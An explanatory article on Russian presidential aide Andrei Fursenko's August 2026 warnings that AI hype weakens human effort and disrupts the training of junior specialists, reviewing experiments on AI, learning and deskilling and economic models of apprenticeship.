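# Andrei Fursenko's August 2026 warning that AI hype is dangerous

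## Andrei Fursenko and the interview of August 2026

Andrei Fursenko is a Russian physicist and official who advises President Vladimir Putin on science and education. In an interview with the state news agency RIA Novosti in early August 2026, he said that hype around artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because people may stop making their own effort and expect AI to solve every problem. Russian media reported the remark on 6 August. Five days later, the Vesti journalist Миронов (2026) quoted him in *Фурсенко рассказал о губительном влиянии ИИ на систему подготовки кадров* as also complaining that AI is destroying the way senior specialists train junior ones.

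Fursenko was minister of education and science from 2004 to 2012 and has since been a presidential aide, a senior official in the president's administration who advises on one field. He also chairs the board of trustees of the Russian Science Foundation, which gives research grants. This background is a good reason to listen to him on how people learn, but his opinion about AI needs evidence from elsewhere.

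The Moscow news channel Moscow 24 summarized the remark in two lines. The headline of its report, Москва 24's *В РФ заявили, что ажиотаж вокруг ИИ негативно влияет на развитие человека* (2026), states that the frenzy around AI negatively affects human development, without naming the speaker. According to the line below it, people may stop putting in effort because they will rely on AI more often to solve tasks.

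Three of the Russian words matter for what follows. *Azhiotazh*, which English reports would render as "hype", is nearer to "frenzy" or "rush". Russians use it for shoppers stripping the shelves, and it describes a crowd's behaviour more than a company's advertising. *Nadeyatsya* means both to hope for something and to rely on it, so it covers both waiting for AI to cure cancer and letting it write an email. *Zadacha* can mean a textbook exercise, a job at work or a problem facing a whole country. "AI will solve every problem" and "people will more often count on AI in solving tasks" can therefore translate much the same Russian thought, although in English the first sounds like a belief about the future and the second like a daily habit.

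### The rest of the interview

RIA Novosti and Prime, a business news agency, both belong to Rossiya Segodnya, a media group owned by the Russian state. On the morning of 7 August, Prime carried two more pieces of Fursenko's interview. Neither mentions AI, and both ended with a notice that the full text would appear on RIA Novosti's site at 13:00 Moscow time. The AI remark very probably comes from the same conversation, though this is an inference from the timing. It came out a day before the full text, while the agencies were releasing the interview in parts. An interview of this kind is a good guide to what an official wants on the record, but not to how his view would hold up under hostile questions.

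On 7 August, Fursenko talked about money and risk in science. In ПРАЙМ's *Фурсенко назвал условие для прихода бизнеса в наукоемкие проекты* (2026), he argued that Russian companies will invest in research once they are confident that a project can work in practice. Companies want to reduce their risks, so someone has to show them the lowest-cost path to the goal. They should also help set the goal, so that they know nobody is selling them a fantasy. He recalled a Soviet joke that science is the best way to satisfy personal curiosity at the state's expense, and said investors need to know that a project will instead solve a problem that matters, for instance to consumers.

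His example was an antiviral vaccine made with plant protein, a project that the Russian Science Foundation supports. He said that nobody has made such a vaccine yet, but that there is serious reason to think it is possible. Developers who had already done relevant work took on the project, and a business partner came forward. He said he would like to believe that it will work out.

He then complained in ПРАЙМ's *Прикладные научные проекты должны иметь право на неудачу, заявил Фурсенко* (2026) that most of the ways the Russian state funds science leave practically no right to take a risk. A negative result still counts as a result in basic science, he said, but when applied work fails, people conclude that the scientist stole the money or at least misspent it. Fursenko wants the foundation's projects to keep a right to risk, provided the risk is reasoned. He said good expert review should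 establish that, with companies taking part when the work is applied. He also objected to scientists applying for money to do work they have in effect already finished, a habit he called worldwide, and said people should not be afraid to start projects.

These remarks help explain Fursenko's warning about AI, though they concern other subjects. He has nothing against high hopes as such. The vaccine is an unproven hope by his own account, but people have assessed the odds, put in money and taken on the work. On this reading, the frenzy around AI worries him because hope can take the place of work. The warning also fits with his efforts to get scientists to attempt hard things, since fear of an auditor and waiting for a better AI model can both keep a researcher from starting a project.

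### A warning inside a policy of adoption

The Russian state is pushing for more AI. It has a national AI strategy that runs to 2030, updated in 2024, and has had a presidential commission on AI since February 2026. On 26 November Putin said that Russia would strive for AI adoption in all areas of the economy and people's lives, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

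Fursenko's later remarks count against reading him as a dissenter from this. On 18 November he sat on a panel about how states plan their scientific and technological development, at a Moscow congress on science and business. ПРАЙМ's *Российские специалисты применяют ИИ для поиска ответов на вызовы будущего* (2026) reports that he described, with evident approval, how Russian specialists look for answers to problems that may arise in the future. Some of their tools involve AI, he said, while others are panels of people from different sciences and with different ideas about social life. He said that a large social or economic problem has several possible solutions, and that each country will probably choose its own, depending on its national character and resources. He also said that "black swans", events that nobody foresaw, can overturn every forecast. "We must be ready for this", he told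 the panel, adding that people have to work out how to react to problems they could not predict, and how to judge factors whose importance may suddenly grow.

In that view, AI is one tool among several and people make the judgements. In August he similarly told Vesti that people should rely on their own intelligence and use AI to open up new possibilities, as Миронов reported. On 2 December he appeared at a congress of young scientists in St Petersburg with Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre. Life.ru's *От освоения космоса до решения глобальных проблем* (2026) lists fundamental education and creative thinking in young researchers among the subjects they stressed.

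So Fursenko can hold, without contradicting himself or the president, that Russia should use AI widely and that Russians should not expect it to do everything. There is still some tension between these positions, because a government that wants AI in every part of life has to persuade people that it is worth having, which raises their expectations. If he is right about how raised expectations affect effort, a successful campaign for adoption would cause some of the harm he describes.

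### The argument, step by step

Laid out in order, his argument goes like this:

1. People expect AI to solve every problem.
2. Because they expect this, they make less effort themselves.
3. Because they make less effort, they lose something worth having.

Hardly anyone believes literally that AI will solve *every* problem, so a fairer version of Fursenko's claim is that many people expect so much of AI that they behave differently as a result. Researchers can test this in surveys by asking whether people expect AI to solve a particular problem without their own work, rather than whether it will be useful or change the world. For example, they could ask a student whether she thinks she will still need to know statistics in ten years, or a manager whether he has put off fixing a process because he thinks software will soon make it irrelevant.

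To call the expectation "hype" is also to claim that it exceeds what AI can do. This too is a factual claim, but it is hard to judge because AI keeps improving. An expectation that was exaggerated when someone formed it can be accurate a year later, so any judgment that something is hype needs a date.

The warning's central claim is causal: expecting AI to do the work leads people to make less effort. A correlation would not establish this, because people who dislike mathematics may both study it less and be quick to believe that AI will do it for them. Their belief would then be an excuse for a choice they had already made. To test the claim, researchers need a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition.

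High expectations of AI could make people work less or more, depending on whether they think AI's help makes an extra hour of their own work less or more valuable. A chemist who expects AI to find a new drug by itself within a few years may not bother to start her own search. But if she expects AI to narrow ten thousand candidates down to fifty, which she must then test in the laboratory, a project that looked hopeless becomes worth starting. She expects a lot from AI in both cases, but in the first she thinks it will replace her work, and in the second she thinks it will make her work more useful. Fursenko's warning fits the first case, and the belief that "AI will solve every problem" is a very clear example of it. It doesn't follow that enthusiasm for AI in general makes people idle.

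The last step, from less effort to a loss, can mean two things. One is that a problem stays unsolved because people waited for AI to solve it and it didn't. This loss depends on the expectation being false. If AI does find the drug, the chemist's lack of effort hasn't harmed the patients. The other loss is to the person, since somebody who never struggles with hard problems does not become good at them, even if AI solves every one correctly. Moscow 24's headline refers to human development, which points to this second loss. If Fursenko meant this, proof that AI can do everything its enthusiasts expect would not answer his warning. It might strengthen his case, because people would have even less reason to try.

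Researchers can measure part of the personal loss by testing what people can do without AI after a period of having it or expecting to have it. Whether the lost ability was worth keeping is a value judgement that no experiment will settle. Few people regret being unable to take a square root by hand, but far more would mind if doctors could no longer recognise a tumour without software, or if adults could not follow an argument over several pages. Fursenko's warning holds only if the abilities at risk are more like these than like square roots, and as reported, he did not say which kind he meant.

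### Believing in AI and using it

Fursenko's warning of 6 August is about what people expect of AI. Most public worry about AI and the mind is about how people use it, such as pupils who have their essays written for them or programmers who paste in code they have not read. Expectation and use are easy to confuse, especially in Russian, where the same verb can mean to hope or to rely, but either can occur without the other. A teenager who has hardly touched a chatbot may decide not to learn a foreign language because he expects machines to translate everything by the time he is grown up. An editor who thinks poorly of AI may still use it every day for first drafts and check each line.

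Belief in AI and use of it also affect people in different ways and at different times. Belief affects the decision whether to start, such as whether to enrol in a course, open a project or train an apprentice. Use affects people once the task is under way, through what is usually called cognitive offloading, handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. People can do this without inflated ideas about AI, as long as the tool is at hand and does that one job tolerably well.

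In an intermediate case, people's trust in a machine grows out of using it. When it is usually right, they come to check its output less carefully, which psychologists call automation complacency. Their trust may be reasonable on average, but it causes harm when the machine is wrong and they have stopped checking. This is probably the closest everyday use comes to what Fursenko described, though it involves no frenzy.

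An experiment that gives one group a chatbot and another group nothing measures the effect of use, but it cannot isolate the effect of belief, because everyone in the chatbot group has both the tool and their own expectations. To isolate belief, a researcher would have to vary expectations while keeping the tool the same, for instance by telling half the participants that it is nearly always right and the other half that it often fails, then measuring how long they work and how many errors they catch. A better design would use four groups, with high or low expectations and with or without the tool. If people with high expectations tried less even without the tool, that would show Fursenko's effect separately from any effect of use.

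The right response depends on whether the harm comes from exaggerated expectations of AI or from using it. If exaggerated expectations make people slacken, then honest information about what AI can and cannot do is an easy remedy, and a presidential aide who tells the public to calm down is already applying it. If use itself does the damage, even people with realistic views of AI will lose skills, and talking down the hype will not help them. Schools and employers would then have to decide which tasks people should still do without AI.

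## What experiments show about effort and skill when people use AI

Nearly all the experiments on AI and effort vary whether or how people use AI, not what they believe about it. Many also test whether people do worse after they lose access to it.

Researchers use separate terms for what can happen when people rely on a tool. *Cognitive offloading* is often sensible, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives writing notes and using a calculator as examples. *Deskilling* means losing a skill because a tool now does the work, so researchers have to compare people with their own earlier selves to detect it. Impaired *skill formation* means that beginners never gain a skill because the tool did the tasks that would have taught them. Researchers detect this by comparing them with beginners who learned without the tool.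 In *automation complacency*, people keep the skill but become less attentive.

A complacent expert can recover by paying careful attention again, an expert who has lost skill needs practice, and a beginner who never learned needs teaching. Any of these problems can cause a poor test result, and researchers can identify which one did only with a suitable comparison.

### Surveys and brain recordings

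In early 2025 much of the evidence was self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used AI and reported how much critical thinking they had done. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. According to Lee and colleagues, critical thinking also shifted towards checking the AI's information, fitting its answers into the work and overseeing the task.

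The survey's obvious weakness is that it relies on workers' own reports of how much thinking they offloaded to AI. A worker who finds a document easier to write may conclude that she thought less about it, and the survey did not test whether she had. The link between confidence in AI and reduced thinking looks like complacency, but people may also trust AI most on tasks that need little thought anyway, in which case trust did not lower their effort. The survey also did not measure skill.

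According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people found that those who used AI more did worse on critical thinking, most clearly among the young, and that offloading mental work statistically accounted for the link. This correlation doesn't show that AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking may be keener to use AI.

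In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without ChatGPT, and Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

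The lingering effect would matter most for Fursenko's claim, but it rests on the fewest people. Only 18 participants remained in the last session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticised the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency, and raised concerns about whether others could reproduce the analyses. Weaker brain activity while a machine writes the essay is what one would expect from offloading, not evidence of damage, and a person who had hired a ghostwriter would probably show it too.

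### Better practice, worse exams

An exam without AI is a better test of skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave one to nearly a thousand pupils in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). They randomly assigned the pupils to practise beforehand with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld direct answers, or without AI.

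Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI during practice but 17% worse in the exam, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a later study of mathematics learners. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) put the exam loss at 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. They give one standard deviation as 0.277, so if the scale runs from 0 to 1, the loss is about 5.3 marks out of 100.

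- The exam loss is 0.19 × 27.7, or about 5 marks out of 100.
- If 5.3 marks are 17% of the average without AI, that average was 5.3 ÷ 0.17, or about 31 marks.
- Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot therefore averaged about 26.
- In practice, for every 10 points that pupils earned without AI, pupils with the chatbot earned nearly 15.

Pupils' practice scores were about 50% higher with the chatbot, but only the exam measured what they could do without it. A teacher who saw only the practice work would overestimate how much they had improved. When a pupil gets stuck and the chatbot supplies the missing step, her practice score goes up, but she loses a chance to learn that step. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that pupils were using the chatbot as a "crutch".

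The 17% is a gap between groups of pupils, and no pupil's score need have fallen over time. Pupils who used the chatbot may well have known more mathematics after practising than before, but less than if they had practised alone. This is impaired skill formation and isn't evidence of deskilling, which is the loss of skills people already have.

Pupils with the tutoring version scored practically the same as the group without AI (0.01 standard deviations lower). The hints removed the harm but did not help pupils learn more than those without AI. The experiment's main limit is its short length. Over several years, pupils who kept failing exams might change how they used the chatbot, or they might fall further behind. Barcaui (2025), whose trial Liu and colleagues cite, found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

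A Harvard experiment published in 2025 had a much more positive result. Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor and tested it on 194 physics undergraduates over two weeks. Each student learned one topic, surface tension or fluid flow, from the tutor and the other in an active-learning class, where students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), made the stronger claim that they learned more than twice as much.

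The tutor differed from an ordinary chatbot, which probably explains much of this. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reported that Kestin gave it the activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The main objection is that two lessons with a carefully built tutor are weak evidence about years with a general one. The Harvard researchers would probably agree, since they argue that unguided use of ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. Their findings are more consistent with those of the Turkish experiment than a reader would expect from the two titles.

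### Doctors who already had the skill

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, are a good group for studying deskilling because they have a skill to lose. In a colonoscopy they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen, and across 20 randomised trials it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

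In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists perform when the AI software is off. The 19 endoscopists worked at four Polish centres and had 27.6 years of experience on average. After the centres introduced the software at the end of 2021, whether it was used depended on the date of the procedure, so the doctors did not choose which patients got it.

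The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They found adenomas in 145 of the later patients, compared with the roughly 184 expected at the earlier rate.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The two periods fell in different seasons, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This suggests that the doctors mainly missed less advanced growths, but advanced ones were too rare in these data to be sure.

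These doctors had almost three decades of practice, so it seems likelier to me that their habits changed in three months than that they lost the ability to spot adenomas. A doctor who has got used to a box appearing around each polyp may search less actively when no box appears.

The eye-tracking work of Troya and colleagues is consistent with this, as endoscopists moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the software was on. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to critics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, printed with the letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They mention automation complacency as a possible explanation and call their study hypothesis-generating. They add that if doctors in the 20 trials also searched less well whenever the software was off, the trials exaggerate its benefit.

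Van de Sande and colleagues object to the word "deskilling". In their view, doctors who can rely on software to spot polyps may focus on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what a growth is. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Their account is plausible, but the Polish data include no measure of the skills that were supposed to improve.

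In June 2026 a Norwegian trial had more reassuring results. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after using the software were nearly the same, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly gained any.

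The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone, as one would expect if complacency caused it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, where some of the Polish loss may have occurred. With 13 doctors, the Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss. For the experienced group, its results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

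Okumura and colleagues also saw no decline in unaided detection after doctors began using AI, in a three-year study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Whether people give up sooner

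Several 2026 studies relate more closely to what Fursenko said about effort. At the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Contractor and Reyes report that those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it, which is again impaired skill formation. The usual objection, which Liu and colleagues also raise, is that the sample was small.

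Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments that directly measured whether people gave up. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant that had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly. The second experiment repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows the results for the final three problems in each experiment.

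| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that made the gap look larger. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone could pass with an assistant supplying answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the repeat, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

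The evidence that people stop trying is weaker than the evidence that they do worse, though the reading experiment did find a clear difference in skipping. Even in the worst case, people who had used AI attempted four out of five of the remaining problems. They were working for a flat fee on exercises that meant nothing to them, and some may have skipped problems out of irritation at losing a convenient tool minutes earlier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

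The researchers offer two explanations for reduced persistence. The first is that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, and ordinary work then feels slow and hard. The second is that people who never work without AI don't find out what they are capable of. The first explanation is close to Fursenko's idea, except that the expectation comes from using AI, even without hype.

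Unlike a 15-minute experiment, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* tracks people studying for their own purposes over a long period. It uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and covers eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. According to *PAUSE*, which puts the data at 3.2 million interactions over ten years, learners spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do for them and later did worse on supervised questions.

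Nobody assigned these learners to use AI, and other things changed after 2022. To account for this, the researchers compared problems that suit a chatbot with problems that don't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. A general decline in diligence should show up in all of them. These comparisons make the study fairly good evidence that many students put in less effort when AI can do the exercise. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told FutureEd, an education policy centre, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

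### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

An experiment by Contractor and Reyes is the best counterweight because it used an ordinary chatbot rather than a special tutor. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They chose at random which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

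On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points above the others' average of 50.0%. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI. The students with AI had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

The later result is less certain than the first. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068), above the usual threshold of 5. On the first test, students in the AI group also broke the rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains roughly a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so rule-breaking on that test cannot explain the lead that remained.

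Contractor and Reyes also found no difference in total study time between the groups, probably because a laboratory offers little else to do. At home, a student who saves twenty minutes by using AI can stop studying. Their result is therefore compatible with *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, because AI may raise what students learn per minute while reducing the minutes they study.

A session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and AI added another 0.28, or about 27%. By a rough calculation that assumes learning grows in proportion to time, a student with AI could study for about a fifth less time and still learn as much as a student without it, but she would learn less if she cut her time in half.

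Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised trials in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. The pool includes the Turkish experiment but not Kestin's, Liu's or Shen and Tamkin's. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. This is strong evidence against the claim that learning with AI generally leaves people less able.

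Results vary widely around the average, though. Some of the larger gains came from organised teaching, such as an eight-week programme in Sierra Leone that built Google's AI into half of the weekly mathematics lessons (a gain of 0.26 standard deviations). Results with a plain chatbot are more mixed. Bassner and colleagues found that programming students in Munich did better on an exercise with AI but learned no more from it. Franco and colleagues had 572 students in Nottingham study Esperanto. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, the kind of reduced effort Fursenko fears, but their exam scores did not differ from the others'.

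The evidence on programming looks equally unsettled. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies and found a small average gain of 0.14, on a scale much like standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Some of those studies let students use AI during the test, so the average does not purely measure what they could do alone.

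### Answers, hints and delegation

Differences in what people ask AI to do explain much of this disagreement. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The few who had the assistant but did not use it solved the most, at 89%.

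Contractor and Reyes saw a similar split when they read their students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most students had asked it to explain things. Only 9% had just had it do the work, and their first essays received much higher marks than those of students without AI. That advantage had vanished a week later, when they worked without AI. Shen and Tamkin's developers also did better if they had asked AI to explain the code than if they had asked it to write the code for them.

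In all three cases, however, people chose how to use AI. Those who asked for hints may already have been more interested in the subject, and might have done well with any tool. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between their groups in a short test beforehand, which slightly reduces this concern, but the test had only three easy fraction problems and did not measure interest in the subject.

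Experiments that steer people by chance towards one kind of use get round this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steered learners did better on later tests than learners who used the same AI freely:

- The tutoring version in Turkey, which withheld answers, was worth 0.18 standard deviations compared with the plain chatbot.
- Requiring pupils to take notes while they used AI added 0.13 to 0.14 in an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues.
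- Written guidance on how to use AI for learning added 0.22 in one by Gallegos.
- A fixed sequence of prompts added 0.78 in one by Hou and colleagues, though with only 95 students.

In Nottingham, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their exam scores. In Munich, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them step by step than from plain ChatGPT. Withholding the answer evidently isn't enough if the student does nothing useful with the hint. The measures that worked mostly had students do something themselves, such as trying the next step or writing a note.

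Hints from AI can teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the difference between the two hint groups was not significant. Human tutors can also supervise the AI, as in a British-run trial with 165 pupils described in Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, where they approved or edited each AI reply before the pupil saw it. This was one of two trials in which AI improved results in live mathematics tutoring.

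Existing skill also matters. Autor and colleagues (2026), whom Contractor and Reyes cite, found that practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Junior lawyers may notice only that the draft is finished, whereas senior lawyers can presumably see why the assistant's wording is better than their own.

Before AI, a student who cared only about the grade still had to read and write to get it, and so learned something. Contractor and Reyes point out that such a student can now use AI to produce the essay without learning. An exam taken without AI restores some of the incentive to learn. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals do something similar by scheduling periods when doctors work with the AI switched off and by checking their performance separately with and without it.

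Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes and limits on use will be enough, because a tool that offers complete answers remains a constant temptation. They want developers to build AI that takes people's long-term abilities into account. Their results offer some hope for simpler measures, since people who asked for hints kept both their persistence and their scores, although most people chose to ask for the answer instead.

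Nobody yet knows how these effects add up across a population. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that this is because AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their systems but not whether those people become more capable, while experiments measure capability only in small groups and particular settings. She proposes linking consenting users' records to regular tests they take without AI, and running experiments that vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempt.

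## The remarks of 11 August 2026 on training young specialists

On 11 August Fursenko discussed how AI affects the training of young specialists. He told Vesti that seniors used to teach juniors by giving them tasks and checking the results, and then taught them to set tasks themselves and judge whether an answer was correct. Skilled people no longer need juniors' help to work efficiently, he said, because using AI is far more effective. Mironov also paraphrases him as saying that people find it easier to use AI than to train specialists.

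Fursenko first said that this system is being "washed out", which suggests slow erosion, but ended by saying that all of it is collapsing. Evidence of erosion would not by itself show a collapse. He advised people to rely on their own intelligence and use AI to open up new possibilities, but said only that they must "somehow" learn to do this.

The warning of 6 August concerned people who expect too much of AI, whereas this one depends on AI being good at junior tasks. If AI did those tasks badly, seniors would still need juniors. The advice to rely on one's own intelligence also fits the problem poorly, because a young engineer who follows it still cannot make an employer hire her or a senior check her work.

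Миронов does not say where Fursenko spoke. That day Putin chaired a meeting of the presidential Council for Science and Education in Novosibirsk, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Council for Science and Education* (2026). The state broadcaster RT reported that the meeting's official subject was infrastructure and platforms for scientific and technological development. Putin opened the meeting by calling for better use of Russia's research schools, computing resources and biological collections. Vesti published Fursenko's words that evening and presented them as remarks to its reporters, not as a speech to the Council.

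Elena Shmeleva, a Council member who heads the Talent and Success foundation, also spoke about AI and training that day. She said that Russia has to train architects of its own AI systems and that it cannot prepare staff for the new synchrotron near Novosibirsk without AI (Миронов, *Шмелева заявила о важности подготовки архитекторов собственных ИИ-систем*, 2026). She was talking about the people who build AI, while Fursenko was talking about people whose first tasks AI takes over. A country could train plenty of AI builders even if its law firms and design offices stopped training anyone.

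### Why an employer might stop training

Economists had described this danger before Fursenko did. They start from the economist Gary Becker's point that a firm that pays to teach a general skill may lose the worker to a rival that paid nothing. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the associate's training, even though nobody decided to stop training people.

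Garicano and Rayo (2025) modeled this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the model's two basic assumptions, that the apprentice has no money to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later. She therefore works in exchange for training, which gives the senior a reason to prolong it.

AI has two opposite effects on this bargain. It does the basic tasks almost for free, so a beginner has to know more before she is useful to the senior. But it also makes advanced trainees more valuable, by making them more productive and giving them more to learn. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects with a ratio, the value of a graduate who uses AI divided by what AI produces alone. A later version of the paper instead compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the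 ratio is above *e*, about 2.718, apprenticeship is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from:

1. Suppose that an apprentice works unpaid for T years, and that her output depends on what she knows. Call her output k, as a share of a graduate's.
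2. She can leave at any time and earn k a year from then on. At an interest rate r, that is worth k/r to her today. Staying to graduate in s years is worth e^(−rs)/r.
3. The senior wants her to know as much as possible, since she then produces more, but not so much that she leaves. The best he can do is keep k equal to e^(−rs).
4. She therefore starts at e^(−rT), and her output grows at the rate of interest. After discounting, every year of her work is worth the same to the senior, and his total gain is T × e^(−rT).
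5. That gain is largest when T = 1/r. She then starts at 1/e, or about 37% of a graduate's output.

If AI alone produces less than 37% of what a graduate does, an apprentice already produces more than AI when she starts, and her bargain with the senior is unaffected. If AI produces more than that, she has to start at a higher level, and the senior has less to teach her in return for her work. The table works this out using illustrative figures, with an interest rate of 10% and a graduate who produces 300 units with AI.

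| Output of AI alone | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 10 years | 100% |
| 150 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 240 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 49% |
| 270 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | 26% |

The senior's gain hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. If real apprenticeships work like this, training could continue almost unchanged for years while AI improves and then disappear within a few more, so steady hiring today would be weak evidence against Fursenko. But the table holds the graduate's output at 300. If AI raises the graduate's output as fast as AI's own output grows, the ratio stays the same and so does the apprenticeship.

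### Who learns from whom

Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that training can get worse even if every junior keeps a job. He studies tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working beside an expert and cannot fully write down. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

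More novices want to work for the best experts than those experts can take. Novices cannot pay for a place, because they have no savings, wages cannot fall below zero and no lender can seize a skill if the borrower defaults. They can offer only their labour, which AI makes less valuable. When AI does some of the routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the rest train under weaker experts. Output rises immediately, but the next generation learns less.

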